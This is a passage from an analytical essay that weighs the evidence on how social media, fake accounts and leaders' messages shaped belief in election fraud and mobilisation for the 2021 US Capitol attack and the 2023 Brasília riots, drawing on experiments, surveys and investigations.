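None of this work can separate the effect of fake accounts from that of real ones. Twitter removed President Trump, well-known activists and QAnon promoters at the same time, so misinformation may have dropped in large part because leaders who used their own names were gone. The removals also came two days after the riot, too late to affect who saw the call to come to Washington.

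In Brazil, the best experiment concerned WhatsApp, which can download pictures, videos and audio automatically. *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content...*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a trial with more than 700 users before the 2022 vote. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to turn off automatic downloads for three weeks and not open the files by hand.

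A few days after the vote, this group remembered fewer of the false rumours that had circulated, by 0.38 standard deviations. That is enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 35th percentile. They also remembered fewer true headlines, though that drop was smaller. An ordinary feature of the app had evidently helped false rumours reach people. The trial did not trace who had made or forwarded the rumours.

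The Facebook evidence from Brazil consists only of reaction counts. *Reviewing the Impacts of Disinformation in Brazil's 2022 Elections* (Taboada, Assis and colleagues, 2023) compared election posts by far-right and left-wing groups from August to December. The far right published fewer posts than the left (411,136 against 491,183) but received more interactions (361 million against 218 million), or about 880 per post against 440. These counts do not show how many people saw the posts or whether real users produced the extra reactions.

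### How many people believed them

Belief in widespread fraud was common among Trump's supporters before vote counting began. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues used national surveys from between 2020 and January 2023 about six kinds of fraud, such as voting twice or tampering with ballots. In August 2020, people who had voted for Trump in 2016 were already more likely than Clinton's voters to think that five of the six happened thousands of times or more.

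After the election the gap widened, as Trump's voters became more likely to believe fraud was widespread and Biden's voters became less likely to. Part of the change may come from the wording, because the August survey asked about American elections in general and the later surveys asked about the 2020 election. Individual answers were stable. For five of the six kinds of fraud, more than three-quarters of respondents stayed on the same side of the "thousands" line from before the vote to after it.

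This timing fits Trump's long campaign of predictions better than a burst of bot activity in November. But surveys alone can't separate the influence of his speeches from that of television, friends or Facebook. To do that, researchers need to change what some people see and then ask them what they believe.

| What researchers changed | Participants | When | Effect on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off Facebook accounts | 19,857 | Six weeks before the 2020 US vote | None beyond ±0.04 standard deviations on the election's legitimacy |
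| Switched off Instagram accounts | 15,585 | The same six weeks | The same |
| Lowered like-minded sources on Facebook | 23,377 | 24 September to 23 December 2020 | None measurable, including on election misconduct |
| Hid reshared posts on Facebook | Drawn from 193,880 volunteers | Autumn 2020 | None detectable on the election's legitimacy or support for political violence |
| Switched off WhatsApp media downloads | More than 700 | Three weeks before the 2022 Brazilian vote | No overall change in belief in false rumours |

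These results count against the idea that a few months of Facebook use turned many ordinary Americans into election deniers, but they are weaker evidence about the dispute itself than they seem.

The two experiments that switched off users' accounts ended too early to measure how the platforms affected people once claims about pens and Dominion machines spread widely. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid some users 150 dollars to stay off the platform for six weeks and a comparison group 25 dollars to stay off for one. The first group got their accounts back on 4 November, a day before Facebook deleted the original Stop the Steal group. The Facebook experiment therefore tested only whether the platform had prepared people to expect fraud.

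However, users who had left Facebook were less likely to believe that people had cast "millions of fraudulent ballots", so Facebook may have made the fraud claim slightly more believable. The evidence is weak because this was one of many survey questions, a few of which could show a difference by chance. The broader measure that included this question, the ability to tell true claims from false ones, improved by 0.042 standard deviations, which was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

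The experiment on like-minded sources ran through the first weeks of the dispute. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of their eight main measures, and they found no subgroup that reacted differently. But the treated group saw only about 0.6 fewer posts a day from repeat spreaders of misinformation, and people in both groups could still hear Trump on television and read him on Twitter. Facebook's emergency measures were also already limiting fraud claims for both groups, so the experiment could not show what the feed would have done without those measures.

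Turning off a platform's algorithmic feed may not undo the effects it has already had. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on X, formerly Twitter. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative in their opinions, but those who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not become less conservative. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch. If Facebook worked similarly, an experiment that changed the feed in September 2020 would have missed the effect of what users had already joined and followed. However, X's feed differs from Facebook's, and neither switch changed users' party loyalties.

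Observational studies also find little effect. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, surveyed Americans five times between September and November 2020 and had browsing and app records for 624 of them. Participants judged whether statements from widely shared news stories were true. They scored about 0.75 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and those who spent more time on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did no worse. Time on a platform is a crude measure, though, because an hour in a Stop the Steal group counts the same as an hour of cooking videos. Participants had also volunteered to be tracked by researchers, which few people deep in a conspiracy movement are likely to do.

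The belief may have persisted more because people had not seen fact-checks than because of what they had seen. In January 2021 Lavigne and colleagues showed half of 3,847 survey participants a shortened fact-check from the Associated Press. On a four-point scale, the fact-check lowered belief in three false fraud claims by 0.20 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.23), and Trump's supporters responded much like everyone else.

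Few of them came across such articles on their own. The researchers also tracked the web browsing of 1,596 people around the 2020 election. Biden's supporters saw an average of 14.3 articles that challenged fraud claims, and Trump's saw 3.5. Trump's supporters read about as much news overall, but they chose different outlets and read less about fraud. Those choices can explain the gap without any fake accounts. The tracking left out social media posts, so it cannot show how many fraud claims the same people saw there.

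The average result of the WhatsApp trial combines two opposite effects. Once the videos stopped downloading, people who normally received political content several times a day became better at spotting false rumours, while people who rarely received any became worse. Bolsonaro's most committed supporters probably resembled the heavy users, so WhatsApp may have strengthened false beliefs among the people most likely to join the protest camps. The trial ended with the campaign, before the camps existed, so it could not measure whether WhatsApp use led people to join them.

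### How people learned of the riots and travelled to them

Experiments on average opinion provide almost no evidence about the crowds, because so small a share of the population joined them. About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in late 2020. If the platform had led one in 10,000 of them to go to Washington, 23,100 people would have gone. A sample the size of the one in the Facebook deactivation experiment would have included about two of them.

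In that experiment, staying off Facebook did lower an index of political participation by 0.167 standard deviations, but mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. Attending a protest or rally, also part of the index, contributed little to the drop.

To show that an online message brought someone to the riot, investigators would need to know what that person saw before deciding to go, and whether similar people who had not seen it stayed at home. Police and prosecutors can often establish what a person saw from phones and accounts, but they have no reason to study whether similar people who had not seen the message stayed at home.

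The timing suggests that Trump drew people to the Capitol. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol*, a draft by House committee staff, concludes that 6 January was not a major target for protesters before his tweet of 19 December and became the main one afterwards. Discord, a chat service, closed a pro-Trump server within hours of the tweet because users had started planning in response. On TheDonald.win, people discussed building a gallows, which restraints would best hold members of Congress, and how to bring weapons. Parler, a platform popular with the far right, sent the FBI warnings about possible danger on 6 January.

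Individual cases follow the same order. Three days after the tweet, Kelly Meggs, who led the Florida chapter of the Oath Keepers militia, wrote on Facebook that Trump had called them all to the Capitol and that they were heading to Washington. Prosecutors quoted the message in their indictment. Meggs used his own account and repeated what the president had said publicly.

The tweet explains when and where people gathered better than why they were willing to go. Thousands had already marched in Washington in November and again in December. Organisers already had mailing lists and the forums already had members, and platform decisions had helped to assemble those audiences. Reddit, for example, had restricted its forum r/The_Donald because of violent posts but let the moderators use it for months to promote TheDonald.win, where users later planned for 6 January.

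Protests elsewhere in the country offer a rough comparison. Jackson, Hendrix and Bernard (2024), in *The Science of Social Media's Role in January 6*, cite research that counted 45 protests in 32 states on the day of the attack. People everywhere had access to the same hashtags and videos, but only the crowd in Washington had just heard Trump tell them to walk to the Capitol. That crowd was also the only one near the building where Congress was certifying the result, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the speech from the effect of the location.

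Jackson and colleagues reviewed more than 280 academic analyses of social media and the attack. They conclude that both large and fringe platforms let extremists and prominent right-wing figures speed up the growth of QAnon and Stop the Steal, and that this contributed directly to the violence. Twenty-two of the studies examine Trump's responsibility.

The literature supports the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. Of the 136 studies that used social media data, half relied mainly on Twitter, and few looked at invitations, recommendations or other design features. Most analysed what people posted, which cannot show why anyone travelled. Jackson had been the committee's analyst for the large platforms, so the review is not an independent check on the committee's findings. It also repeats the exaggerated account of Facebook's super-inviters.

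*Perception and Mobilization of "Truth"* (Hoffman, Leslie and Ifeanyichukwu, 2025) coded nearly 1,500 tweets that political and opinion leaders posted between the election and the attack on the Capitol. Tweets that called for action were moderately more likely to contain violent language, and tweets with false claims about the election drew a lot of engagement. This is good evidence of what identifiable leaders were telling their followers, but it does not show whether the tweets led anyone to travel to Washington.

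Brazil has no single message like Trump's tweet, and it is often unclear who first wrote the invitations to "Selma's party". Taboada and colleagues describe how a daily flow of messages in WhatsApp and Telegram groups kept people outside the barracks believing that the army was about to step in, that Alexandre de Moraes was about to be arrested and that somebody would soon annul the election. If that is right, the groups did more to keep already convinced people in the camps until January than to convert anyone. The description is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by interviewing campers or comparing camps.

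They are less careful with another example. Online claims that opinion polls were untrustworthy rose fourfold from August to September 2022, and soon afterwards Bolsonaro's supporters beat up an interviewer from the polling firm Datafolha. The attackers may have read the claims online, but they may equally have heard them from Bolsonaro or from people they knew. A single assault after a rise in posts does not show which.

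Investigators in Brasília made more progress by tracing who paid for the buses. Four days after the attack, the federal Attorney General's Office asked a court to freeze the assets of 52 people and seven companies that it suspected of paying for them. A free seat removes one of the main obstacles to joining a protest a thousand kilometres away, and whoever hires the bus has to give a real name or a company's. Offers of transport also circulated on Telegram. Matching the phone numbers behind those offers with the bus contracts would show whether the same people advertised the trips and paid for them.
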